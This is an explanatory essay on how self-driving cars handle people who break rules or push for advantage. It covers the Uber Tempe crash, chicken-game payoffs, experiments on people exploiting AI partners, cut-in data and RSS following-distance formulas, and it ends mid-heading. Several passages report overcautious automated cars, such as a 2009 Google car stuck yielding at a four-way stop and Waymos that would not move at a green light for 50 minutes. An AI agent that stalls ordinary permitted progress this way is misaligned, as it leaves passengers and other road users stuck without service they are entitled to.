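# How AI agents should behave among people who break rules and act aggressively

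## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

An AI agent is a software system that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal, with little or no moment-to-moment human direction. In shared spaces such as roads, pavements and markets, it meets people who make mistakes, take shortcuts, push for advantage or occasionally attack, and its designers must decide in advance how it should respond. Most of the evidence comes from driving. Automated cars have mixed with ordinary traffic since about 2009, and robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a human driver, now cover large distances. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, had counted more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026.

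In 2009, a Google test car could not get through a four-way stop, a kind of American junction where every approach has a stop sign. Every driver there has to stop completely, and whoever arrived first generally has the right of way, the legal entitlement to go first where two paths cross. The car kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely and let it go, but they kept inching forward to gain an advantage, so it stayed where it was. *Google's Driverless Cars Run into Problem* (Richtel and Dougherty, 2015) reported the episode in the New York Times six years later. The full article, which also ran in The Irish Times as *Crashes not the fault of the driverless car, says Google*, has only two sentences on the episode, with no location or length of wait. It is an anecdote, though later statements from Google's engineers fit it well.

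By October 2011 the team had a remedy for such junctions. *IROS gets earful on Google's self-driving cars* (Owano, 2011) describes a conference talk in which Chris Urmson, the project's technical lead, showed that the car now yielded according to the rules of the road. If other drivers did not reciprocate, it moved forward a little to signal that it was about to go. Urmson said that a robot car could not drive in the real world without such programming. Brad Templeton, a consultant who had worked with Google's team, explained in The Robot Report that at most four-way stops, if a driver does not assert their turn, other drivers will take it, even if they arrived later.

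Assertiveness means taking a turn one is entitled to, or signalling the intention to take it, while still able to avoid a collision. Creeping forward is a mild form of it. Deference means giving way even when entitled to go first. The 2009 car ended up deferring to everybody, although its designers had only meant it to wait for others to do what the law required.

People close to the field disagreed about whether the cars or the human drivers were at fault. Donald Norman, a design researcher at the University of California, San Diego, told the newspaper that the cars were "too safe" and had to learn the right amount of aggression, which would vary with the local culture. Dmitri Dolgov, who led the project's software, said in the same newspaper that human drivers needed to be "less idiotic". A few months later he put it differently in Insurance Journal's *Driverless Car Accidents Pile Up As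 They Obey Laws* (2015): "Driving is a social game." Both complaints may be fair, but a car's designers can change only how the car behaves.

### Four kinds of conduct

A norm violation is conduct that breaks a written rule or a shared expectation, even if many people do it. Violations have different causes, and a response that suits one cause can be useless or harmful for another.

Some violations are mistakes. In August 2015 a Google car slowed for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, the employee at the wheel applied the brakes, and a sedan hit the car from behind, giving the employee mild whiplash. The sedan's driver had nothing to gain from the collision, so no policy of rewarding or punishing other drivers would have prevented it. Leaving room and behaving predictably help with mistakes. Google observed that the car, without the employee's intervention, might have braked less hard and travelled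 closer to the crosswalk, giving the sedan slightly more space, but the company could not tell whether that would have been enough to prevent the collision.

Habitual violations include rolling through a stop sign, driving slightly over the speed limit and changing lanes without signalling. Most people who commit them don't think they are doing anything wrong. In The Irish Times, Bill Windsor, a safety expert at the insurer Nationwide, gave the example of lane-departure warnings, which beep when a car drifts out of its lane. Some drivers switch them off because they are annoyed that the warnings also beep when they change lanes on purpose without signalling. Such habits are regular, so an agent can learn to expect them. They also raise the question of mirroring, which means adopting the violations that people around the agent commonly commit.

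Unlike mistakes, pushing for advantage depends on what the pusher expects the other party to do, so an agent's policy partly determines how much of this behaviour it meets. Windsor's Volvo had adaptive cruise control, which kept the recommended distance from the car ahead. This left enough room for another car, and drivers in the next lane often tried to squeeze in. An agent's exploitability is how much others can gain at its expense by predicting that it will give way.

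Hostility is conduct meant to obstruct, frighten or damage. Someone might stand in front of a robotaxi to trap its passenger, or overtake it and brake hard to provoke a crash. Stopping is normally the safe response to a person in the road, but in the first case it helps the attacker trap the passenger.

These categories are hard to tell apart at a junction. A driver who edges over the stop line may be inattentive, may never stop fully, may hope to jump the queue or may want to scare the robot. The sensors record much the same movement in each case, so the agent's reaction in the next second has to be safe whichever explanation is true. Distinguishing between motives matters more for policies that apply over many encounters.

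### Where assumptions about obedience enter

Many driving systems divide their work into three steps, which they repeat many times a second. The perception step turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. *The latest chapter for the self-driving car*, by Google, reports that Google's software could detect hundreds of objects at once, including a stop sign in a crossing guard's hand and a cyclist's gesture before a turn. The prediction step estimates where each object will go next. The planning step then chooses a path and speed that keep the car out of the predicted paths of everything else.

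An assumption that people obey rules can enter at any of these steps, and prediction is the most obvious one. In March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport crashes, the software predicted an object's path from its recent movements and the typical goal of that type of object. It usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane. It assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, although it could still predict a crossing from the person's observed speed if it kept recognising the person as a pedestrian.

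The software never recognised her as a pedestrian. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. The software then labelled her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each change of label wiped the record of her earlier movements. So it kept predicting either that she was stationary or that she was travelling along the next lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. The planner then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to guard against false alarms. The human operator, who had been looking down towards a phone, took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the collision. That was technically a disengagement, which is when the automated system stops driving during a test and a person takes over.

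The investigators found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", although jaywalking is common on busy roads. The unstable labels, the braking delay and the inattentive operator also contributed to the death. Uber later changed the system to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as the system allows even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

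Sometimes the faulty assumption concerns courtesy more than law. In February 2016 a Google car moved left within a wide lane to get around an obstruction, at about 2 miles per hour, and hit the side of a bus travelling at 15. DW's *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus* quotes Urmson as saying that the system had tracked the bus but had predicted that it would slow down. The test driver expected the same. Inquirer's *Google self-driving car collides with bus* reported that Google then changed the software to reflect that buses and other large vehicles are less likely to yield.

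Assuming the worst of everybody does not solve this. On a 2015 ride with New York Times reporters, a Google car detected an oncoming vehicle approaching a red light too fast and jerked to the right in case it had to avoid a collision. The other driver stopped in good time. A better predictor would assign probabilities to what people may do, and the planner would prepare for the dangerous possibilities without treating each one as certain. Google's cars managed this at least once. In a case Urmson showed in a March 2015 talk, a car stayed put when its light turned green because it anticipated that a cyclist would ride through the red.

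In the four-way-stop episode, the problem seems to have been in planning. The car was waiting for other drivers to come to a complete stop, and they never did.

### The game of chicken

Better prediction would not fully solve the four-way stop, because the other drivers are predicting too. Game theorists describe such situations with the game of chicken, in which each party chooses to push on or yield. A party gains by pushing on if the other yields, but both lose badly if neither yields. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) used a version with the following payoffs, in points that they converted to small sums of money.

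| | Driver B yields | Driver B pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver A yields** | A gets 70, B gets 70 | A gets 20, B gets 100 |
| **Driver A pushes** | A gets 100, B gets 20 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Suppose driver A believes that B will yield with probability *p*. If A yields, A can expect 70*p* + 20(1 − *p*) points, or 20 + 50*p*. If A pushes, A can expect 100*p* points. Pushing is therefore better when *p* is above 0.4. At exactly 0.4, both choices are worth 40 points.

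Now suppose B is an automated car that always yields, and A knows this. Then *p* is 1, and A gets 100 points by pushing and 70 by yielding. Pushing carries no risk, so A does not need to be malicious or reckless to do it. People seem to reason this way in laboratory games. Karpus and colleagues found that participants yielded less often to an AI partner than to a human one.

A real collision is far worse than zero points. If each driver lost 1,000 points in a crash, the same calculation would put the threshold at about 0.97, so even a 3 percent chance that the other car would not yield would make pushing unattractive. The risk of a crash probably explains much of the ordinary politeness between human drivers. It doesn't protect a car that is certain to yield, because the threshold stays below 1 however bad a crash would be. A responsible designer cannot restore the doubt by having the car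 crash now and then.

The game has two stable outcomes in which neither driver would gain by switching alone: A goes and B waits, or B goes and A waits. A right-of-way rule such as "first to arrive goes first" exists to pick one of them, and it works as long as each driver expects the other to follow it. If A learns that B will back down regardless of who arrived first, A has no selfish reason to respect the rule.

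The model's two players choose once and simultaneously, whereas drivers watch each other for several seconds and can change their minds, so a few inches of forward movement can be informative. The model also treats each meeting as isolated. But robotaxis are recognisable, and thousands of them may run the same software, so what a commuter learns from one car on Monday is likely to hold for a different one on Tuesday. A predictable habit of yielding is therefore easier to exploit in a fleet than in any single human driver. The model also excludes mistakes, since nobody chooses them for the payoff, and an attacker may rank the outcomes differently than the model's players do.

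### Two opposite failures

An agent can fail by letting others push it aside until it makes no progress, or until it blocks everyone behind it. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* that single-minded caution can make some driving tasks impossible. To merge onto a busy highway, for instance, a driver has to nose out and encourage others to slow down. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reported that in 2026 a woman spent 50 minutes behind two Waymo cars that would not move at a green light, and finally called the police. Excessive deference may not have been the cause, but the effect on the people stuck behind is the same.

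An agent can also add to the danger. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported the two incidents behind the decision. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers during a traffic break, in which police cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. Waymo said the construction-site incidents involved no collisions or injuries. The company then paused freeway driving nationwide and issued a recall, carried out through a software update, that also covered junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argued that human drivers handle such moments because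 driving is a social behaviour as well as a matter of rules. The regulator acted on these situations even though Waymo's cars have 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes overall than the company's benchmark for human drivers.

Caution does not always reduce danger. Fortune (2015) noted that human drivers had rear-ended Google's cars in 12 of the cars' 16 minor accidents up to then, and suggested over-cautious driving as a possible reason. The count alone cannot establish this, because human drivers also rear-end each other. Still, Insurance Journal described cars that stopped abruptly when they sensed a pedestrian near the edge of a road, which could surprise the driver behind.

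Adjusting only how timid or bold a car is doesn't help a designer much, because a change that corrects one failure can cause the other. Some conditions should presumably stay fixed however bold the car is. A safety limit, such as a minimum gap, is one that the agent keeps whatever other road users do, meaning anyone in traffic, whether driving, cycling or on foot. Within those limits, the designer has to decide when the car should insist on its turn and how it should make that clear. If people keep pushing in, the designer must also decide whether and how to make pushing in less rewarding, given that a collision is not an acceptable threat. Where drivers habitually speed, a car that keeps exactly to the limit may surprise the people around it, but a company that programs its cars to speed has decided in advance to break the law with an entire fleet. The designer must also decide in advance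 whether the car should wait, try to leave or call for help when somebody deliberately traps it.

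## Measuring how far people exploit an agent that yields

People can gain by pushing past a car that always yields, as the game of chicken shows, but they don't take every advantage open to them. Researchers have tried to measure how often they would take this one. The earliest attempt covered here was a model of pedestrians. Laboratory games for small sums of money followed, and several teams have studied how drivers behave around cars that are automated or look automated. The laboratory evidence is fairly strong, at least for Americans, while the road evidence is weaker and mostly points to smaller effects.

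### Crossing in front of a cautious car

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, which Adam Millard-Ball of the University of California, Santa Cruz, published online in October 2016, models how pedestrians and cars interact at crosswalks. It starts from the observation that pedestrians on most streets give way to cars even when the pedestrians have the right of way, because they have far more to lose from a collision and can't rule out that the driver is drunk or inattentive. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball says that crossing the street involves instantly calculating "the odds of survival."

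In a simplified version of that calculation, crossing now rather than waiting is worth *b* to the pedestrian, being hit is a loss of *L*, and the car fails to stop with probability *q*. Crossing is worthwhile if (1 − *q*)*b* > *qL*, or equivalently if *q* < *b*/(*b* + *L*). Nobody can put an exact figure on *L*, but if being hit were a million times as bad as having to wait, the pedestrian should cross only when the chance of the car failing to stop is below about one in a million.

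With a human driver, *q* is too high for most people's comfort. Millard-Ball argues that an automated car brings *q* close to zero because it is never drunk or distracted and it follows the law. If the car has enough distance to brake, people can cross with impunity. Stepping into the street may be enough to make it slow down, and cyclists can likewise move into the middle of the lane.

People can exploit an automated car's yielding only if they recognise that the car is automated. Yvkoff (2016), in *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, noted that pedestrians would hesitate while they could not tell which cars had a human driver, and that Volvo planned to leave its pilot cars unmarked. Today's robotaxis are easy to recognise, so they probably meet this condition.

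The model also assumes that pedestrians don't fear errors, which is harder to accept. Yvkoff doubted that many people would bet their lives on the work of fallible engineers. Robotaxis also don't always yield. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars in one week that did not stop when he tried to cross his street in San Francisco. Waymo has also experimented with making its cars "confidently assertive", according to Wilkins in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*. Pedestrians on Fowler's street therefore have little reason to assume that *q* is near zero.

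Millard-Ball did not regard all of this as abuse, because some pedestrians would only be taking the right of way that the law already gives them at crosswalks, where they now wait for cars. Walking and cycling would become faster relative to driving, children could play on residential streets, and planners could move passenger drop-offs to the edges of busy districts. People in cars would be worse off, and Millard-Ball compared their experience to driving down a street "filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". Automated cars might also cut in on each other, since each could count on the other to brake.

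Cities might respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking. Or people might keep driving themselves, as Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* explains, because a human driver keeps an advantage at the crosswalk that an automated car gives up. All of these outcomes depend on pedestrians behaving as the model assumes. Millard-Ball had not tried stepping in front of an automated car himself. He said in UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change* that he wanted to, but always noticed the cars too late.

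### Mistrust or exploitation

In this model, only fear holds the pedestrian back. Real people also hold back out of consideration for each other, and Karpus and colleagues wanted to know whether they show an AI the same consideration. Earlier studies had found that people cooperate less with machines than with other people. They might have been protecting themselves from machines they expected to act selfishly, or taking advantage of machines they expected to cooperate.

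Designers need to know whether the problem is mistrust or exploitation, because the remedies conflict. A company should advertise how considerate its agents are if people mistrust them, but if people are exploiting them, they would learn from the same advertisement that they can push in safely.

The 2021 study comprised nine experiments with 1,975 participants in the United States, recruited through Amazon's online labour market. Each participant played one game, only once, so they had no reason to build a reputation or teach their partner a lesson. They were paid 50 cents plus a bonus of up to two dollars. The researchers told participants truthfully whether their partner was a human or an AI, and programmed the AI to cooperate as often as human participants had in the same role. In the first eight experiments, participants also predicted what their partner would do.

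In the trust game, the first player can either stop, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between giving both players 70 points and taking 100, which leaves the first player with nothing. Because the first player has already cooperated, mistrust cannot explain a selfish choice.

Among second players, 55 of the 73 who faced a human cooperated, compared with 26 of the 77 who faced an AI. The odds of cooperating with an AI were about a sixth of the odds of cooperating with a human, a very large effect for this kind of experiment. First players, who had no opportunity to exploit anybody, trusted the AI as readily as they trusted a human.

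| Game and role | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

The trust game had 403 participants, and the other three games each had just over 200. None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant, which counts against the mistrust hypothesis.

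In chicken, as in the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time. Cooperating in chicken means yielding, and 72 of 104 participants (69 percent) yielded to a human, compared with 56 of 100 who yielded to an AI. Among those who expected their partner to yield, and so could gain by not yielding themselves, the rates were 73 and 57 percent. The evidence is weaker here than in the trust game. Karpus and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for lower cooperation with the AI, and got a p-value of 0.025. A two-sided test would have given about 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance.

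Participants may have acted selfishly because they wanted to beat the machine. In the trust game, the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, acting selfishly against a cooperative partner both earns more money and leaves the partner behind, so we can't tell which of the two a player wanted. The stag hunt separates these motives because a player has to give up 50 points to finish ahead. If both players cooperate, they get 100 points each, whereas a player who defects against a cooperator gets 50 and leaves the other with nothing.

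People who were keen to outdo machines should have accepted that loss more often against the AI. The overall difference, 86 against 80 percent, was not statistically significant. Among participants who expected cooperation, there was a small drop from 98 to 91 percent, which Karpus and colleagues attributed to participants' lower confidence in their predictions about the AI. Rivalry may play some part, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of the much larger gap in the trust game. This is mildly good news for designers, because if most people push in for gain, removing the gain should discourage them.

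Four further experiments repeated the trust game with 422 people and chicken with 214, using different descriptions of the AI. Half of the participants learned that the AI earned money for an institution it represented, and the other half heard nothing about how it reasoned. People again exploited the AI in the trust game under both descriptions. In chicken, more people cooperated than before. The researchers attributed this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to a general increase in caution and goodwill, plausibly because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The chicken result makes the findings harder to apply to driving, because chicken is the game that most resembles a junction.

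The ninth experiment, with 326 participants, used a new game in which the partner could only have cooperated out of kindness, since cooperating risked a loss and offered no chance of extra profit. When the partner was human, 21 of 49 participants returned the favour, compared with 11 of 51 when it was an AI. Participants who exploited the AI also reported feeling less guilty than those who exploited a human.

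### Other countries and repeated meetings

All of those participants lived in the United States. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared the 604 Americans who had played the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma earlier with 600 people in Japan who played the same games. In the trust game, 66 percent of Japanese second players cooperated with a human and 56 percent with an AI. In the prisoner's dilemma, 41 percent of Japanese players cooperated with a human and 42 percent with an AI.

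The data from Karpus and colleagues suggest that people exploit artificial agents less in Japan than in the United States, but they do not support the researchers' claim that such exploitation is absent in Japan. Japanese second players still cooperated less with the AI than with humans, and the researchers calculated that their study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed across the two games. In the trust game, the odds ratio between cooperating with an AI and cooperating with a human was 3.9 times as high in Japan as in the United States (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 10.6). In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between the countries was not statistically significant.

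Guilt may be part of the explanation. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, and Americans at 0.7. Americans who had exploited a human averaged 1.5. These are correlations, and people in different countries may also report emotions differently, although Japanese participants used the ends of the scale in other situations. The researchers speculated that driverless taxis will catch on in Tokyo before New York if people behave on the road as they did in the games, but they did not test the game of chicken in Japan.

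Nobody received the AI's points in the Japanese experiments or in most of the American ones, so they are a better model of an empty robotaxi than of one with a passenger who is late for work. In *Exploiting the machine* (2025), Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues addressed this at the Universitat Jaume I in Spain with an artificial agent that played the prisoner's dilemma on behalf of a person. Participants were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a human in one-shot games, but cooperated less with the agent in games of several rounds. The researchers compared participants' choices with their beliefs about what their partner would do, and so identified people who refused to cooperate while expecting their partner to cooperate.

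The one-shot result differs from the American one and resembles the Japanese one. People may have been more considerate because the agent represented a person, but the experiment also used different participants in another country, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. The repeated games are probably more relevant to a robotaxi fleet with shared software, and in those games representing a person did not protect the agent from exploitation.

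Concealing that the agent is a machine can help in such games. Karpus and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which cooperation collapsed once people knew that their partner was a machine. A car with nobody in the driver's seat cannot conceal this. Conversation may also help, since *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports that people cooperated with agents given a "fair" persona as often as they did with humans, but there is no time for a conversation at a junction.

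### What drivers do around automated cars

In a road experiment reported in *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026) disguised a Cadillac as a self-driving car, using "self-driving" signs and a roof pod. They drove the car on Maryland highways with and without the signs and compared how other drivers behaved. A researcher sat at the wheel on all 48 trips, but on half of them the car's driver-assistance system steered and the researcher's hands stayed out of sight.

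Other drivers noticed the signs and seemed curious and a little wary. About 30 percent of those who passed the car with signs looked at it for more than two seconds, compared with 3 percent when it had none. They took roughly 5.5 to 6 seconds to pass the car with signs, about a second longer than for the plain car. They were also more likely to move a lane further away (4.8 against 2.5 percent). But the signs made no statistically significant difference to tailgating or to cut-ins, defined as entering the lane less than 0.6 seconds ahead of the car.

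The study appeared in June 2026, but the driving took place in 2019, when no company was testing driverless cars in Maryland. Drivers there had had no chance to learn from experience that such a car would give way. The experiment therefore measured how drivers new to driverless cars react to a label, and it can't show how they would behave after a year of sharing the road with robotaxis. Only 168 cut-ins occurred across all conditions, so a modest effect could also have gone undetected.

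How far people exploit an automated car may depend a good deal on what they know about it. *In the driver's mind* (2024) compares experiments on gap acceptance, which is how small a space drivers will use to pull out or turn in front of another vehicle. Drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of automated cars in two experiments where the researchers had told them how those cars behave. Experiments without such a briefing found no significant difference, and neither did a new one on overtaking towards an oncoming car. The comparison covers only a handful of studies, and the paper presents the effect of knowledge as a hypothesis. If it is right, research on inexperienced drivers will underestimate exploitation in cities where people have had time to learn how the cars behave.

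Waymo's recordings from public roads provide some of the missing evidence. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses them to compare 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo cars with 3,172 in front of human-driven cars nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of a human driver. The difference is 0.22 standard deviations, which researchers would normally call small. It remained when the comparison was limited to cases where the cars being cut off were travelling at similar speeds.

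Drivers left less than 10 metres in 68 percent of cut-ins in front of a Waymo and 52 percent of those in front of a human driver. But they left less than 5 metres in only 9 percent of cut-ins in front of a Waymo, compared with 14 percent in front of a human driver. If drivers were recklessly bullying Waymos, one would expect these closest cut-ins to be more common too.

There are reasons to be careful with these figures, and the two-metre difference deserves little weight until somebody reproduces it. As Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge, a Waymo car keeps a longer distance from the vehicle ahead, so other drivers have different opportunities from the start. Their paper is also inconsistent. They report in one place that the vehicles cutting in were typically faster than the Waymo, so the gap would have been growing, but in another that the Waymo was at least as fast in 91 percent of cases.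 They also report a median minimum distance during the manoeuvre of 12.10 metres, which is larger than the median distance at its start. Their definitions make that impossible.

Earlier road research is also unsettled. According to *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024), the first field studies found that drivers could exploit automated cars by merging abruptly in front of them, while a later one attributed drivers' reactions to how much they trusted the technology. Studies of recorded traffic have found that people follow automated cars more closely than they follow human drivers. This isn't necessarily exploitation, because following closely doesn't get a driver ahead, and drivers may find a car that brakes smoothly easier to follow.

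Crash records add little, because a driver who pushes in successfully causes no crash. But they suggest that any extra boldness around driverless cars has not led to more rear-end collisions. *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that other vehicles hit driverless Waymos from behind 40 percent less often than they hit human-driven cars in the same areas. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* counted 48 rear-end collisions among 78 serious Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026. The Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle in only six of those 48.

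Much of the evidence on pedestrians is what people say they would do. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a 2022 survey by Zhao and colleagues in which 493 Australians reported a stronger intention to cross in risky situations in front of automated cars than in front of human drivers. They also perceived less risk and more reason to trust the car. In a 2024 study by Feng and colleagues, 589 people in China answered questions about virtual videos of a crosswalk. Those who trusted automated cars more were more willing to cross, but participants still tended to wait when the car was close or approaching fast. Both results fit Millard-Ball's reasoning about perceived risk. However, answering a survey is much safer than stepping into the road, and some people who say they would cross will not do so.

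### From cents to collisions

The laboratory and the road differ most in the consequences of guessing wrong. In the American chicken game, the AI yielded about 69 percent of the time. With the payoffs given earlier, pushing therefore earned 69 points on average and yielding about 55, a difference of nearly 30 cents. Pushing was just as profitable against a human, who yielded equally often. Participants who yielded to a human were passing up money, presumably out of consideration or because they disliked the risk. Since participants expected humans and AIs to yield about equally often, they seem to have pushed more against the AI because they were less considerate toward it.

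If a crash meant losing 1,000 points, as in the earlier example, an agent that yielded only 69 percent of the time would be far too dangerous to challenge. Even somebody who felt no guilt about exploiting a machine would have good reason to wait. The experiments by Karpus and colleagues show that many Americans drop their consideration for the other party when they deal with an AI. Fear of a crash is a separate restraint, and on a fast road it may be enough on its own.

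How much people still fear the cars depends partly on how reliable the cars are. Anyone who remembers the Uber death in Tempe has a reason to stay on the pavement, but that reason weakens if cars almost never make such an error. Safer cars could therefore be exploited more often. Crash statistics would not necessarily show this, because the effect would be cars that stop more often and arrive later.

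The laboratory games are probably also a better guide at low speeds, such as at a four-way stop or in traffic crawling towards a merge, where a wrong guess usually results in a dented bumper. The drivers who edged past Google's car in 2009 behaved roughly as the games would predict. The games are a poor guide to whether a person will walk in front of a car at 40 miles per hour, when a wrong guess could be fatal. If the measurements hold up, the Waymo cut-ins would fit this distinction, since there were more moderate intrusions and fewer extreme ones.

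Even rare exploitation can cause trouble. If one in a hundred pedestrians steps out in front of a robotaxi, a car that passes 500 pedestrians in an hour will stop five times. Some of those pedestrians will also make mistakes, such as stepping out when the car has no room to brake, taking a human-driven car for a robotaxi, or doing the same in ordinary traffic out of habit. None of the studies described here measured such mistakes. Measuring them would require watching the same crosswalks for months or years as robotaxis become familiar, and recording how people treat human-driven cars there too.

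## Setting safety limits that hold whatever others do

A self-driving car has to avoid hitting people however often they push in, and usually before it can tell why they are doing it. Its designers therefore fix some safety limits in advance. No limit can guarantee that the car will never be in a crash. On a busy highway, a car in the middle lane has others on every side and can't rule out one of them swerving into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argued that designers can make the weaker promise that the car will never cause a crash and will be careful enough to make up for other people's reasonable mistakes.

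### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), comes from Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. It interprets the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts work out what "reasonable" means case by case, after something has gone wrong, which is no help to a planner that has to choose a speed now. RSS replaces the word with distances and braking rates, and it builds on five rules:

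1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

Under the right-of-way rule, priority never entitles a car to drive into somebody. If another car is stuck in the junction when the agent's light turns green, the agent has to wait. Intel (2019), which owned Mobileye at the time, described this as part of an unspoken social contract among careful drivers, who give up the right of way if others claim it. RSS does not deal with drivers who learn to claim it every time.

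The model compares the agent with each nearby vehicle separately. It calculates a minimum safe distance lengthwise and another sideways, and treats the situation as dangerous only if the actual gaps are shorter than both. Two cars side by side in their own lanes, for example, are too close lengthwise but far enough apart sideways. In a dangerous situation, each driver must make a "proper response". An agent that has got too close to the car in front must start braking within its response time and keep braking, at no less than a set rate, until the gap is safe again or the agent has stopped.

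Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that if everybody responds properly, nobody collides. They reasoned that every dangerous situation begins from a safe one, and that the minimum distance leaves just enough room for the proper response to end safely. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the part about lengthwise distances with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. But the guarantee no longer holds if other drivers break the proof's assumptions, for example if the car in front brakes harder than the model allows for.

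### The minimum following distance

The formula for the following distance imagines a bad case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The agent takes a moment to respond and, in that moment, is still accelerating. It then brakes, perhaps less hard than the car in front. The minimum gap is the extra distance the agent covers before both cars have stopped:

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

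- *d* is the minimum gap between the agent's front bumper and the other car's rear bumper. If the formula gives a negative number, *d* is zero.
- *v* is the agent's speed and *u* is the speed of the car in front.
- *t* is the agent's response time.
- *a* is the most the agent might accelerate during that time.
- *b* is the braking rate that the agent can count on achieving.
- *B* is the hardest braking that the agent expects from the car in front.

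Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². The agent covers 10.25 metres before it starts to brake, by which time its speed is 21 m/s. The car in front needs 25 metres to stop. The agent's braking distance depends on what the designer assumes about its brakes.

| Assumed braking of the agent | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Stopping distance of the car in front | Minimum gap |
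|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 10.25 m | 55.1 m | 25 m | 40.4 m |
| 8 m/s² | 10.25 m | 27.6 m | 25 m | 12.8 m |

A car at this speed covers 40.4 metres in two seconds, so the cautious assumption gives the same gap as the two-second rule, which Mobileye describes as an intuitive way for human drivers to keep a safe distance. The bolder assumption gives a gap of about 0.6 seconds.

The required gap also depends on response time. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the vehicle, where response time includes the time messages take to travel. In the cautious example, each extra tenth of a second of delay would add about 3 metres to the gap.

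### How a safe gap attracts other drivers

Suppose the agent keeps its 40-metre gap and a 5-metre-long car from the next lane pulls into the middle of it at the same speed. That car is now 17.5 metres ahead of the agent, which is 22.5 metres too close. Under RSS, the driver who cut in is at fault, but the agent must still get out of a dangerous situation, even when no collision is coming. If the agent slows down by 2 m/s, it takes about 11 seconds to restore the gap, and another driver can then cut in.

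Each cut-in delays the agent by little more than a second, so a passenger would hardly notice a few of them. But if somebody cuts in every 11 seconds, the agent never regains its gap and stays at 18 m/s in a lane where everyone else wants to do 20. The drivers behind it have to slow down too, or change lanes and perhaps cut in themselves. Windsor made much the same complaint about his Volvo's cruise control.

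The 13-metre gap is far less inviting, because a 5-metre car would have only 4 metres to spare at each end. In the recordings that Alhuraish and colleagues analysed, the median driver who cut in front of a Waymo left it about 7.6 metres. A driver who left that much room here would be only about 0.4 metres from the car in front.

Designers would be wrong to simply assume strong brakes. Suppose the agent keeps the 13-metre gap on a wet road, where it can brake at only 6 m/s² while the car in front still brakes at 8. In the formula's bad case, the agent hits that car at a relative speed of about 8 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different values for wet or icy roads, so the agent could keep the short gap on a dry day and lengthen it in the rain. That seems better than using one figure for all weather, provided the agent can tell how much grip it has.

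The agent can also choose how abruptly it restores the gap after another car cuts in. In Mobileye's account of the cut-in rule, a human driver brakes slightly and steers away only if a crash seems imminent. Dropping back gently disrupts the traffic behind less, but it leaves the agent too close for longer.

### Deciding which misconduct to expect

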